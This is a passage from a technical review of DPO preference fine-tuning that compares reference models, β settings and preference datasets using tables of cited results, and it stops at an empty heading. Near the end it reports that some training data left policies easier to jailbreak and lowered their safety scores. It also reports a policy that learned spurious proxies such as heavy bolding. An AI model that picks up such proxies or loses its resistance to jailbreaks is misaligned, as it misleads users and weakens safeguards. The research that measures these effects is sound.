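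Developers who train models to use tools now worry more about a different kind of drift. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the weights can assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, and these differences can build up over long tasks. In TMax, instability increased when a task took more than 10 turns and was absent below 5. Newer remedies ignore tokens whose two probabilities differ too much. They keep the policy close to the version of itself that produced the text, so there is no outside model whose qualities it could copy.

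Answers that a program can check may still be incoherent in ways the program doesn't measure. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), on training a model to reason in Greek, cites an earlier result in which a small model, rewarded only for correct answers, stopped keeping to the intended language altogether. A reward for consistent language fixed this without reducing accuracy. The paper's own plan for reinforcement learning has no KL penalty.

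## Does a better reference produce a better model?

Removing or loosening the reference shows whether a policy needs one, but not whether a better reference would produce a better policy. Wu and Echarghaoui claim that the reference passes on no task-specific qualities, which implies that a better one would not improve the policy. Several groups have tested this by upgrading the reference in DPO. Most of the better references produced better policies, but the strongest chat model tested was a poor reference for one of the two policies trained with it.

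### Two stronger references

Liu and colleagues used DPO to train the two policies from their other experiments, one built on Mistral 7B and the other on Tulu 2, with stronger chat models as references. On AlpacaEval 2, the reference models have length-controlled scores of 20.55 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and 34.40 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which is ten times as large. The policies scored 7.57 and 8.50 before DPO. The table shows their scores afterwards, with dashes for settings that the paper doesn't report.

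| β | Mistral, own reference | Mistral, Mistral Instruct | Mistral, Llama 3 70B | Tulu 2, own reference | Tulu 2, Mistral Instruct | Tulu 2, Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | 18.74 | 13.29 | – | 7.61 | 9.79 |
| 1 | – | 20.25 | 9.59 | – | 7.85 | 11.17 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 19.58 | 10.99 | 9.38 | degenerate | 10.31 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 17.18 | 15.37 | 7.86 | degenerate | 9.16 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 15.34 | 11.70 | degenerate | degenerate | 3.29 |

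With its own reference, Tulu 2 did best at β = 0.02, where it scored 10.46.

Replacing the Mistral policy's own reference with Mistral Instruct raised the best score from 16.25 to 20.25, a gap of about two standard errors, counting only the noise from sampling instructions. The comparison at β = 0.1 is cleaner because only the reference changed and it didn't require picking the best of several runs. There the score rose from 14.03 to 19.58, about three standard errors.

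This looks like transfer, since the policy's best score is just below the reference model's 20.55. Liu and colleagues also used their best DPO-trained Mistral policy, which scored 16.24, as the reference for a new run from the original SFT model. The new policy reached 16.75, again close to its reference's score.

The best β was 1.0 in both cases, against 0.01 when the SFT model was its own reference. This is because, at β = 1.0, a pair's weight falls to 0.05 once the policy margin is 3 above the reference margin, so a policy that started as a copy of its reference would hardly move. When a better reference favours the chosen answer more strongly than the policy does, training raises the policy margin roughly to the reference margin and then stops. If the reference favours it less strongly, the pair gets almost no weight. The labels and the reference together determine which pairs the policy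 learns from, but the reference alone largely determines how far its margin moves on each, so training is close to copying the reference.

But the reference's own score doesn't predict the result. Llama 3 70B writes much better answers than Mistral Instruct, yet the Mistral policy did worse with Llama as its reference than with Mistral Instruct at every β where both scores exist. With Mistral Instruct as its reference, Tulu 2 stayed below the 8.50 it scored before this training, and at three of the five settings it produced unusable text.

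### Does the reference have to resemble the policy?

Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger reference helps only when it is compatible with the policy. They say that Mistral Instruct and the Mistral policy come from the same base model. Tulu 2, which comes from Llama 2, did better with Llama 3 as its reference than with Mistral Instruct. The reference and policy don't have to share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Llama 3 and Tulu 2 have different tokenizers, and DPO still works because it uses only each model's log-probability for the whole answer.

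The explanation rests mostly on two of the four pairings of policy and reference. Tulu 2's gain from Llama 3 was 0.7 points, well within the noise, but Mistral Instruct clearly helped the Mistral policy and harmed Tulu 2. The reference was the same in both of those cases, so its quality can't account for the difference. But besides belonging to different families, the two policies had different supervised training data, and one started slightly ahead of the other.

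Differences in size also complicate the comparison. The only reference that clearly helped has 7 billion parameters, like the policies, and the one that failed to help Mistral has 70 billion. With Llama 3 as the Mistral policy's reference, the score goes from 13.29 to 9.59 to 15.37 as β falls, which suggests that a single run at each setting is not very reliable. A better test would give one policy several equally good references from different families.

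Liu and colleagues call for a way to measure compatibility in advance. They mention the KL divergence between the two models but expect estimates of it to be too noisy.

A simpler possibility is that how well a model writes is the wrong measure of how good a reference it is. DPO uses only the reference's margins on the answer pairs, and other models wrote the answers in UltraFeedback. A model that writes excellent answers may still give uninformative margins on text it would not have written. This would explain how a 70-billion-parameter model could be a poor reference, although Liu and colleagues don't report how accurately their stronger references ranked the pairs.

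### Choosing the SFT checkpoint

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a much larger figure in *Select Before Use*. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during supervised fine-tuning and commonly keep the one with the lowest loss on validation data. Li and colleagues argue that this choice often fails because supervised fine-tuning teaches imitation, whereas preference fine-tuning needs a model that can tell better answers from worse ones. They propose a score called RewardRank, which requires no additional training and estimates how well a checkpoint agrees with the preference objective before preference fine-tuning begins.

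Selecting the reference this way, using the recipe for the Zephyr chat model, raised the length-controlled win rate by up to 67.6% in relative terms, which would take a win rate of 15% to about 25%. But in Li and colleagues' pipeline, the selected checkpoint is also the starting model.

The starting model alone could account for a gain this large. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) reports a supervised fine-tuning run on Mistral 7B, with no preference stage and no reference model. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss had a length-controlled win rate of 16.5%, while the one with the best win rate on held-out instructions reached 29.77%, a relative gain of 80%. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) also finds that validation loss and task success favour different checkpoints, in models trained to answer questions over several steps. Validation loss was lowest after the first pass through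 the data in 10 of 11 runs, but task success always peaked in the third pass or later.

*From SFT to RL* (2026) offers indirect evidence on how much the reference contributes. It trains models to find security flaws in code, starting preference training after either one or five passes of supervised fine-tuning. Using five passes instead of one improved the DPO policy by 34.9% in relative terms, but the ORPO policy by only 14.5%. ORPO has no reference, so its gain must come from the starting model. The extra gain under DPO might come from a better reference. Alternatively, ORPO might gain less because its built-in supervised fine-tuning term can make up for a weak start, and the paper favours this kind of explanation.

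### References trained on the same pairs

Pan and colleagues avoided confusing the effect of the reference with that of the starting model. Their method, Pre-DPO, trains a policy with DPO or SimPO, then uses that policy as the reference for a second run. The second run starts from the original model and uses the same preference pairs, so only the reference is new. They call it a guiding reference.

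The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. For each starting model, Pan and colleagues trained one policy with a DPO-trained reference and another with a SimPO-trained reference.

| Starting model | DPO-trained reference, own score | Policy trained against it | SimPO-trained reference, own score | Policy trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B after SFT | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
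| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B after SFT | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

Every policy did better than its reference, by 2.5 points on average. Longer training doesn't explain this, because two passes of ordinary DPO gave the two Llama models scores of 11.0 and 35.2, compared with 12.5 and 39.3 for Pre-DPO with the same amount of compute.

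Pan and colleagues present these results as evidence for their method, but the table also tests whether a better reference produces a better policy. In three of the four rows, the reference with the higher score produced the better policy. In the fourth, the references were only half a point apart. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries, the pattern held in all four rows. The most striking case is the Qwen model after SFT, where the two references differed by 9.9 points and the resulting policies by 9.8. Both runs used the same starting model, pairs, loss and β, and the only other difference was a slight one in learning rate. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that any fluent reference works equally well.

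Everything that either reference had learned beyond the starting model came from the same preference pairs, so neither brought in outside knowledge. The policy benefited from what an earlier run had learned from those pairs, and SimPO had evidently learned more from them than DPO. Pan and colleagues suspect that SimPO's length normalisation gives it an advantage when answers differ greatly in length. The two answers differed by an average of 46.5% of the longer one's length in the UltraFeedback pairs used for the SFT models, but by 22% to 30% in the pairs built for the Instruct models, where SimPO had no advantage. If they are right, the policy gained some of the benefit of length normalisation from its reference, although its own loss had no such term.

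Pan and colleagues attribute the improvement to better weights on the pairs, with more weight on those the policy can learn well and less on those that conflict with the rest. A reference can influence a DPO policy only through these weights, so transfer would also have to work through them, although the two are sometimes presented as alternatives. It is more useful to ask what a reference must have learned to produce good weights.

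One possibility is that a reference works better when it has already been trained on the preference pairs used to train the policy. To test this, Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback at random into halves A and B, trained a DPO reference on each, and used each reference to train the policy on both halves. The policy started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after SFT.

| Reference | Win rate, training on A | Win rate, training on B |
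|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 11.6 | 13.9 |
| Trained on A | 13.9 | 13.8 |
| Trained on B | 12.9 | 14.1 |

On each half, training worked best with the reference that had already been trained on that half's pairs. The reference trained on A was the weaker model, scoring 11.6 against 13.9, but it gave better results on A than the other reference. This suggests that familiarity with the pairs matters more than general quality. However, the advantage of the familiar reference was 1.0 point on A and 0.3 on B, both smaller than the standard error of a single score, which is about 1.2. On B, neither reference improved noticeably on ordinary DPO.

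A guiding reference might also help simply because training on the pairs tends to raise its margins on them, so the policy has to reach larger margins before the weights fall. Pan and colleagues found higher average weights after Pre-DPO and interpreted this as better use of the data. But such a reference would almost inevitably raise the weights somewhat, and adding a constant to every reference margin would have a similar effect.

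### Pairs that the reference ranks wrongly

Yuan and colleagues tested a constant of this kind together with a better reference. Their method, HyPO, treats a negative reference margin as zero, so the reference doesn't affect pairs where it favours the rejected answer. In the full version, 10 is also added to every reference margin, and the reference is a SimPO-trained model from the same family. They then removed these two additions in turn, using Llama 3 8B policies.

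With both the constant and the SimPO-trained reference, HyPO had length-controlled win rates of 34.7% from the SFT model and 49.5% from the Instruct model. Without the constant, these fell to 33.2% and 47.4%. With the usual reference instead of the SimPO-trained one, they fell further, to 29.3% and 45.3%. Ordinary DPO scored 24.3% and 40.9%. Averaged over these scores and the corresponding raw win rates, the constant added 1.5 points and the better reference added 4.1. The information in the reference margins seems to matter more than their overall size.

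Answer length may again be part of what the policy learned from the reference. For the Instruct policy, the better reference raised the length-controlled win rate by 4.2 points but the raw win rate by only 0.3. The judge chose the policy's answers about as often as before, so nearly all of the gain came from the correction for length.

HyPO also improved on DPO by ignoring the reference on some pairs. It discards the reference's margin whenever the reference ranks a pair differently from the label, and with neither addition it still scored 4.7 points higher than ordinary DPO on average. Discarding margins is still necessary with a better reference, since even the SimPO-trained model ranked many pairs wrongly. On UltraFeedback, then, the reference helped when its ranking matched the label and hurt when it didn't. If the reference were useful mainly for correcting bad labels, discarding its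 margin on the mismatched pairs should have made the policy worse. Results might differ on a dataset with less reliable labels.

Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, used the reference to decide which pairs to train on. They kept a pair only if the reference's per-token log-probabilities for the two answers differed by more than a threshold, in either direction. GPT-4's quality scores for the two answers were further apart in the pairs that passed, even when the reference gave the worse answer the higher probability. The size of the log-probability gap can therefore indicate that two answers differ clearly in quality without indicating which is better.

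Training on the selected pairs gave scores up to 0.4 points higher on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10. One Llama policy went from 7.40 with all the pairs to 7.80 with 31% of them. The gains were larger for coding, mathematics and reasoning. Mistral 7B's best score was 0.17 points higher than with the full dataset, and with only 21% of the pairs it still scored slightly higher, at 6.99 against 6.96. The number of pairs may therefore have hardly mattered, and a smaller random sample might have done nearly as well. The paper compares the selected pairs with the full dataset, so it can't rule this out.

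These methods differ in which pairs they weight most. HyPO gives more weight to pairs that the reference ranks wrongly, many of which are presumably hard to learn. *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* (Zhu, Shi et al., 2026) filters out the hardest and most ambiguous pairs, because these can dominate training when the reference is poorly aligned with people's preferences. Pre-DPO also reduces the weight of difficult pairs. The papers all report or predict better policies, which suggests that the standard reference produces rather poor weights and that several different corrections help.

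### References that change during training

Another way to get a better reference is to update it as the policy improves. Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed this for DPO in 2024 as Trust-Region DPO (TR-DPO). Yuan and colleagues used TR-DPO as a baseline, and it beat ordinary DPO in all four of their settings.

| Starting model | DPO | TR-DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 22.6 | 24.9 | 32.8 |
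| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.1 | 36.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT | 24.3 | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 |

The gains in length-controlled win rate range from 1.4 to 7.5 points, but they are weak evidence of transfer from the reference to the policy. An updated reference is a recent copy of the policy, so it contains nothing the policy hasn't already learned. Each time the reference becomes an exact copy, every pair's weight returns to 0.5, even if the pair had almost stopped contributing. Pan and colleagues also argue that frequent updates weaken the regularisation and make the weights more uniform. A smaller β also keeps the weights close to 0.5 for longer. Yuan and colleagues tried only β values of 0.01 and 0.1 for ordinary DPO, so some of TR-DPO's advantage may arise because the baseline was pulled too strongly toward its reference. Resetting the reference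 also made little difference in Ackermann and colleagues' DPO runs.

TR-DPO's updated reference and Pre-DPO's guiding reference are both trained policies, but the two methods use them differently. TR-DPO continues training the policy from its current weights, and updating the reference loosens the constraint on it. Pre-DPO resets the policy to its original weights, so the reference is already further trained than the policy at the first update.

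### A small policy with a large reference

Le and colleagues' results for very small policies suggested that the half-billion-parameter policy in the seven-reference experiment was too small to benefit from a stronger reference. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (Dong, 2025) reports large gains at both 0.5 and 3 billion parameters.

Dong's method, Selective-DPO, compares the probabilities that the reference and the policy give each token. The loss uses only the 40% of tokens for which the reference's probability is furthest above the policy's in the chosen answer, or furthest below it in the rejected answer. The scores below are win rates on Arena-Hard.

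| Method | Reference for the 0.5B policy | Win rate | Reference for the 3B policy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 12.1 | – | 15.3 |
| DPO | SFT model | 13.4 | SFT model | 16.6 |
| Selective-DPO | 0.5B | 14.5 | 3B | 17.9 |
| Selective-DPO | 10B | 22.5 | 33B | 26.9 |

Replacing a reference model the same size as the policy with a much larger one added 8 points in one case and 9 in the other, several times the gain from ordinary DPO. With 500 queries, both increases are more than three standard errors.

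But the reference has more influence here than in ordinary DPO, because it also determines which tokens are selected and so can change the direction of the update within a pair. Training raises the policy's probability only for tokens that already have a higher probability under the reference, which is much like training on a larger model's outputs. Dong describes the reference as a source of knowledge distillation, or training a small model to match a large one. An explicit distillation method with the same large models scored 20.3 and 24.7.

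The 0.5B policy still scored 19.3 when the loss kept 80% of the tokens, so strict selection isn't essential to the gain. Dong doesn't report ordinary DPO with the larger reference, so we can't tell how much of the gain needs no selection. Dong also anonymised the models, so nobody can check whether the policy and reference came from the same family. The results show that a 0.5B policy can learn a good deal from a stronger reference when the loss is designed for that purpose.

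### Why seven references looked alike

Wu and Echarghaoui found almost no difference among six of their seven reference models, while Pan and colleagues found a difference of nearly 10 points between two. The most likely reason is that the studies differed in how strongly training kept the model close to its reference.

In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, the choice of reference mattered far less when β was smaller. At β = 0.1, the Mistral policy's scores under its three references ranged from 10.99 to 19.58, a spread of 8.6 points. The spread fell to 1.8 at β = 0.01, then widened to 3.6 at β = 0.005, where all three policies were getting worse.

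In the seven-reference experiment, the pull was weaker still, equivalent to an ordinary β of about 0.001. The best values with Pan and colleagues' guiding references were between 0.05 and 0.2, or 50 to 200 times as large. They too found that a guiding reference usually needs a larger β than the starting model does. For the Qwen model after SFT, the best value rose from 0.005 to 0.2. An experimenter who tunes β with the ordinary reference and then keeps it fixed is therefore likely to underestimate how much a better reference can help.

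A chat model with 8 or 9 billion parameters almost certainly writes better answers than one with half a billion, but DPO can use only a reference's ability to rank answers. Wu and Echarghaoui's six good references were about equally accurate at ranking the test pairs. By contrast, Pan and colleagues' references had trained on the same pairs they later weighted, so their margins carried more information about those pairs than an ordinary chat model's would.

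The choice of measure probably contributed to the difference in results, though nobody has tested how much. Almost all the gains from better references are in win rates or similar grades for generated text. Wu and Echarghaoui measured ranking accuracy, which might not have shown gains of that kind.

The amount of training explains less than one might expect. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 6,000 updates, but Pan and colleagues made about 480, in a single pass through UltraFeedback with batches of 128. Wu and Echarghaoui made 200 updates on the same dataset. These last two studies differed more in the amount of data, with about 61,000 pairs for Pan and colleagues and 5,000 for Wu and Echarghaoui. With few pairs, there is less for a reference to sort, and a guiding reference trained on them would have learned less.

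None of these experiments tests the "task-specific" part of the claim. They score policies mostly on general instructions, and a higher overall score doesn't show which abilities improved. No one has taken two references that are equally good overall, one stronger at mathematics and the other at safety, and checked whether the resulting policies differ in the same way. Better references have produced better policies when the pull toward the reference was strong enough. The gains seem to come from better use of the preference pairs, some control over length, and, in Liu and colleagues' Mistral runs, perhaps general answer quality. It is still unknown whether a particular skill can pass from reference to policy through DPO.

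## What does changing the preference data show?

Wu and Echarghaoui attribute most of the fine-tuning signal to the preference pairs, but they did not test this by changing the pairs. Other researchers have changed the pairs while keeping the model and training method fixed. The resulting policies differ widely, which partly supports the claim. The same experiments also show that a policy often learns something from the pairs other than the quality the labels were supposed to capture.

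### One model, fourteen datasets

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, used DPO to train the same SFT model, Tulu 2 13B, separately on each of 14 preference datasets. They scored each policy on 11 benchmarks grouped into six skills. The table shows five of the datasets and three of the skills.

| Preference data | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average of six skills |
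|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| SHP-2, scraped from the web | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged scores | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

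The best and worst datasets produced policies 9.5 points apart, and the worst left the model 5.3 points below where it started. The number of pairs explains little of this gap, since 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer improved the model more than half a million pairs from the web.

Changing the algorithm mattered much less. On five of the datasets, Ivison and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, using a reward model fitted to the same pairs. PPO raised the average by only 0.7 points over DPO, while the best and worst of the five datasets were 6.3 points apart under either algorithm. The datasets also ranked in the same order under both. A dataset's value therefore seems to be a property of its pairs, whether the policy learns from them through the DPO loss or through a reward model.

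Truthfulness improved by up to 12.7 points and instruction following by up to 8.6, but factual knowledge stayed within a point of the SFT model for all 14 datasets. The preference pairs evidently had much more effect on how the model answers than on its factual knowledge.

These datasets differ in prompts, answers, labels and size all at once, so comparing them can't show which of these matters. Only the two versions of UltraFeedback differ almost only in their labels. One ranks the answers by a single overall score, and the other averages separate scores for aspects such as helpfulness. The second did 0.7 points better. Ivison and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferences matters more than the quality of the answers, but later experiments with tighter controls give conflicting results.

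### The chosen answer or the contrast?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the chosen and rejected answers in each pair separately. They collected five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a separate reward model, and built datasets by pairing answers of different ranks. The policy always started from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model, which had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2. The table shows the results for about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs.

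| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Mean reward of chosen | Mean reward of rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2% |
| Best | High | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8% |

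Improving the chosen answers from low to best raised the win rate by 10.7 points. Making the rejected answers worse, from high to worst, raised it by only 2.9 points, even though their reward changed by more. Per unit of reward, changing the chosen answers had about five times the effect of changing the rejected ones.

Both changes also widen the gap between the two answers, so Pan, Cai and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effect of the gap from that of quality. When the chosen answers stayed the same, widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8, which could easily be noise. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap roughly the same added 8.7 points in one comparison and 7.1 in another.

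On AlpacaEval 2, the policy could have learned nearly everything by imitating the best answers, without comparing them with worse ones. Supervised fine-tuning on the best answers alone, with no reference model, reached a win rate of 35.8%, only 0.7 points below DPO trained on the best and worst answers. DPO had a larger advantage on the other benchmarks, from 0.9 points on GSM8K to 5.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

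Pan, Cai and colleagues also find that DPO almost turns into imitation when the chosen answers are fixed and the policy itself generates the rejected ones during training. The gradient of a model's log-probability, averaged over its own samples, is zero. So if all pairs have equal weight, pushing down the policy's own answers has no net effect, and only the push towards the chosen answers remains. With a small β the weights are nearly equal, so the update is approximately supervised fine-tuning plus a weak pull towards the reference. In their test, this version of DPO scored 37.6%, close to the 35.8% from imitation.

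### Two weak models and a stronger one

Imitation can help only if the chosen answers are better than what the policy already writes. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tests pairs in which neither answer is better than the policy's own. It proposes that the policy can still learn from the difference in quality between the two answers, the delta. If so, supervised training on the chosen answers should not improve the policy, while preference training should make it write better answers than the chosen ones.

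To make each preference pair, Geng and colleagues have a small model and an even smaller one from the same family answer the same prompt, and they treat the larger model's answer as the chosen one. No person or judge model looks at the answers. They applied this method to the prompts from Tulu 3 and trained the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model that Pan, Cai and colleagues used. The original Tulu 3 pairs, by contrast, contain answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and labels from GPT-4o.

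| Source of the pairs | Chosen model's own average | Policy's average on 11 benchmarks | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 79.8 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 81.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 83.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tulu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 | 84.2 | 32.8 |

The pairs from two small Qwen models did as well as the much more expensive originals. Their 0.4-point lead means little, because Geng and colleagues tuned the settings for each dataset and kept the best of five random seeds for their best one. The 6.2-point gain over the SFT model is far too large for tuning and seed selection to explain.

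The best row, however, is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks. Qwen2.5 3B is about as good as the SFT model on average, but it is better on 7 of the 11 benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scores 63.1 and the SFT model scores 31.2, so the policy could have improved there just by imitating Qwen's answers. The smallest pair is a better test, because Qwen2.5 1.5B is worse than the SFT model on 9 benchmarks and the policy trained on its answers still improved on 8 of them.

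Direct comparisons with supervised training support the same conclusion. Geng and colleagues removed every answer in UltraFeedback that came from a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or better, then trained two Llama models on the rest. Supervised training on the chosen answers lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. The 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 57.8 to 54.0 with supervised training and rose from 57.8 to 59.0 with DPO.

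In another experiment, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was trained with its own answers as the chosen ones, so none was better than it could already write. The 3-billion-parameter Llama wrote the rejected answers. DPO raised the average score by 0.4 points, and reversing the labels lowered it by 0.7. These effects are small, but the reversal shows that the direction of the labels matters. Researchers have used random rewards as a similar control in reinforcement learning.

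### What makes a difference useful

Geng and colleagues trained policies on answers from all 21 pairs of seven Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the quality of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Policies improved more when the average difference in score between the paired models was larger, but the gains levelled off above a difference of about 0.55. The original Tulu 3 pairs fit the same curve.

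The quality of the chosen answers mattered mainly when it was low. Chosen answers from Qwen2.5 1.5B gave smaller gains than the difference in quality would predict. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the policy's own, better ones added little. DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model gave a larger gain than supervised training on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model. The SFT model had already learned from strong answers, including some by GPT-4o, so further supervised training may have had less to add.

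The recipe also worked with other labels, another starting model and another loss. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of pairs and gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size-based labels. The weak pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 SFT model's average from 50.0 to 55.0, while that model's original pairs raised it to 54.8. SimPO, which has no reference model, reached 62.4 when trained on the best weak pairs. It gained 5.2 points, compared with 6.2 for DPO, so most of the improvement from these pairs doesn't require a reference model in the loss.

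These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Pan, Cai and colleagues, who found that the quality of the chosen answer matters most and its contrast with the rejected answer hardly matters. Part of the disagreement may come from the range of quality differences each group covered. If gains level off once the difference is large enough, most of the pairs in the first table of rewards may already have been past that point, so that only the quality of the chosen answers still affected the results. The two groups measured quality on different scales, so this can't be checked from their figures.

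Both groups started from the same SFT model and used AlpacaEval 2, so their win rates can be compared. Pan, Cai and colleagues reached 36.5% with the best answers in their collection, and Geng and colleagues reached 36.1% with answers from a 3-billion-parameter model. However, Geng and colleagues used different prompts, more pairs and more tuning. Excellent chosen answers are evidently one way to reach that score, but they aren't necessary.

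### How a policy can surpass both answers

A formula that Pan, Cai and colleagues derive helps to explain this. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen answers and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones, and suppose the two answers in a pair are drawn independently. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

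The data enter only through the ratio of the two distributions, so their absolute quality drops out.

Suppose every answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong. The reference is right 50% of the time, the chosen answers 40% and the rejected answers 30%. In 28% of pairs the chosen answer is right and the rejected one wrong, and in 18% the reverse is true. The remaining pairs give no information about correctness. The labels favour right answers by 28 to 18, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.56 at $\beta = 1$ and raises the policy's accuracy from 50% to 61%. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is raised to the tenth power and the best policy is right 99% of the time, though a real run would stop well short of that. Imitating the chosen answers would move the policy down towards 40%.

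Pan, Cai and colleagues nevertheless think it unreasonable to expect a policy to become much better than its chosen answers. They point to the case where $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model. The formula then reduces to $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen answers. Outside that case, their formula allows the policy to surpass the chosen answers.

Geng and colleagues give a different argument, using a much simpler kind of model. In logistic regression without an intercept, a classifier is a direction in space, and with suitably distributed data its error rate is the angle between that direction and the true one, divided by 180 degrees. A student with 80% accuracy is 36 degrees from the truth. Two teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60% are 54 and 72 degrees away. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, along

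$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the worse one. The better teacher's component along the true direction is $\cos 54° = 0.59$ and the worse teacher's is $\cos 72° = 0.31$. Their difference is 0.28, so the step has a component towards the truth even though both teachers are worse than the student.

The rest of the step comes from the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, random errors are almost at right angles to the student's own errors, so they rarely make the student worse as long as training stops before the teachers' errors accumulate. With these accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student.

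The assumption that errors are random may not hold for language models, which learn from much of the same text. Mistakes that both teachers share cancel out, but the argument can fail if the better teacher shares more of the student's mistakes than the worse one does. In practice, training on answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model paired with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the policy worse. Both answers in a pair became less probable during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was learning to avoid rejected answers that were much better than its own.

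### What the difference consists of

A preference pair records which answer was chosen but not why. Any property that is more common among chosen answers than rejected ones becomes part of the signal, in proportion to how much more common it is. Suppose 70% of chosen answers and 60% of rejected ones are correct, while 50% of chosen answers and 25% of rejected ones contain a bulleted list. If the two properties are independent, the formula above gives an implied reward of 0.44 for being correct and 1.10 for containing a list. The policy would be trained to favour a list two and a half times as strongly as a correct answer, even if every annotator cared more about correctness.

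Geng and colleagues demonstrated this with bold section headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model, asked to include bold sections, wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. After training on pairs in which the chosen answer had three sections and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81.1, with almost every word in bold. Supervised training on the three-section answers instead lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4, and training on pairs with three sections in both answers left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The model had learned from the three-versus-two pairs that more sections were better, but not how many were enough.

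In the main experiment, the larger Qwen model more often got the answer right, gave more detail, or worked through a problem where the smaller one stated only the result. Working through a problem is partly a matter of style, but it can also raise scores in mathematics. A simple preference for length can't explain these gains, since the chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 776. For the other two pairs of models, the rejected answers were longer still, perhaps because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. Some of the training signal may just have been to avoid this repetition.

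The labels can introduce a preference for length even when the answers stay the same. When GPT-4o relabelled the best weak pairs, the resulting policy wrote answers about 200 characters longer on AlpacaEval 2. Geng and colleagues attribute its lower length-controlled win rate to the benchmark's correction for length.

Changing the preference data often made safety worse unintentionally. Ivison and colleagues found that training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena pairs improved instruction following by 6.5 points but cut the safety score by 33.7. They suggest that the volunteers who vote there generally prefer more toxic answers. A milder explanation is that voters prefer answers over refusals, so the policy learned to refuse less.

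Geng and colleagues' best policy also became worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Its resistance score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. They point out that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion one, so training on the difference between their answers would push the policy towards less resistance. This can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Llama model resists jailbreaks better than the smaller one, and the score of the policy trained on their answers still fell to 82.0. The original Tulu 3 pairs lowered the score to 79.1, so the prompts that all these datasets share may be partly responsible.

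### What people reward in conversation

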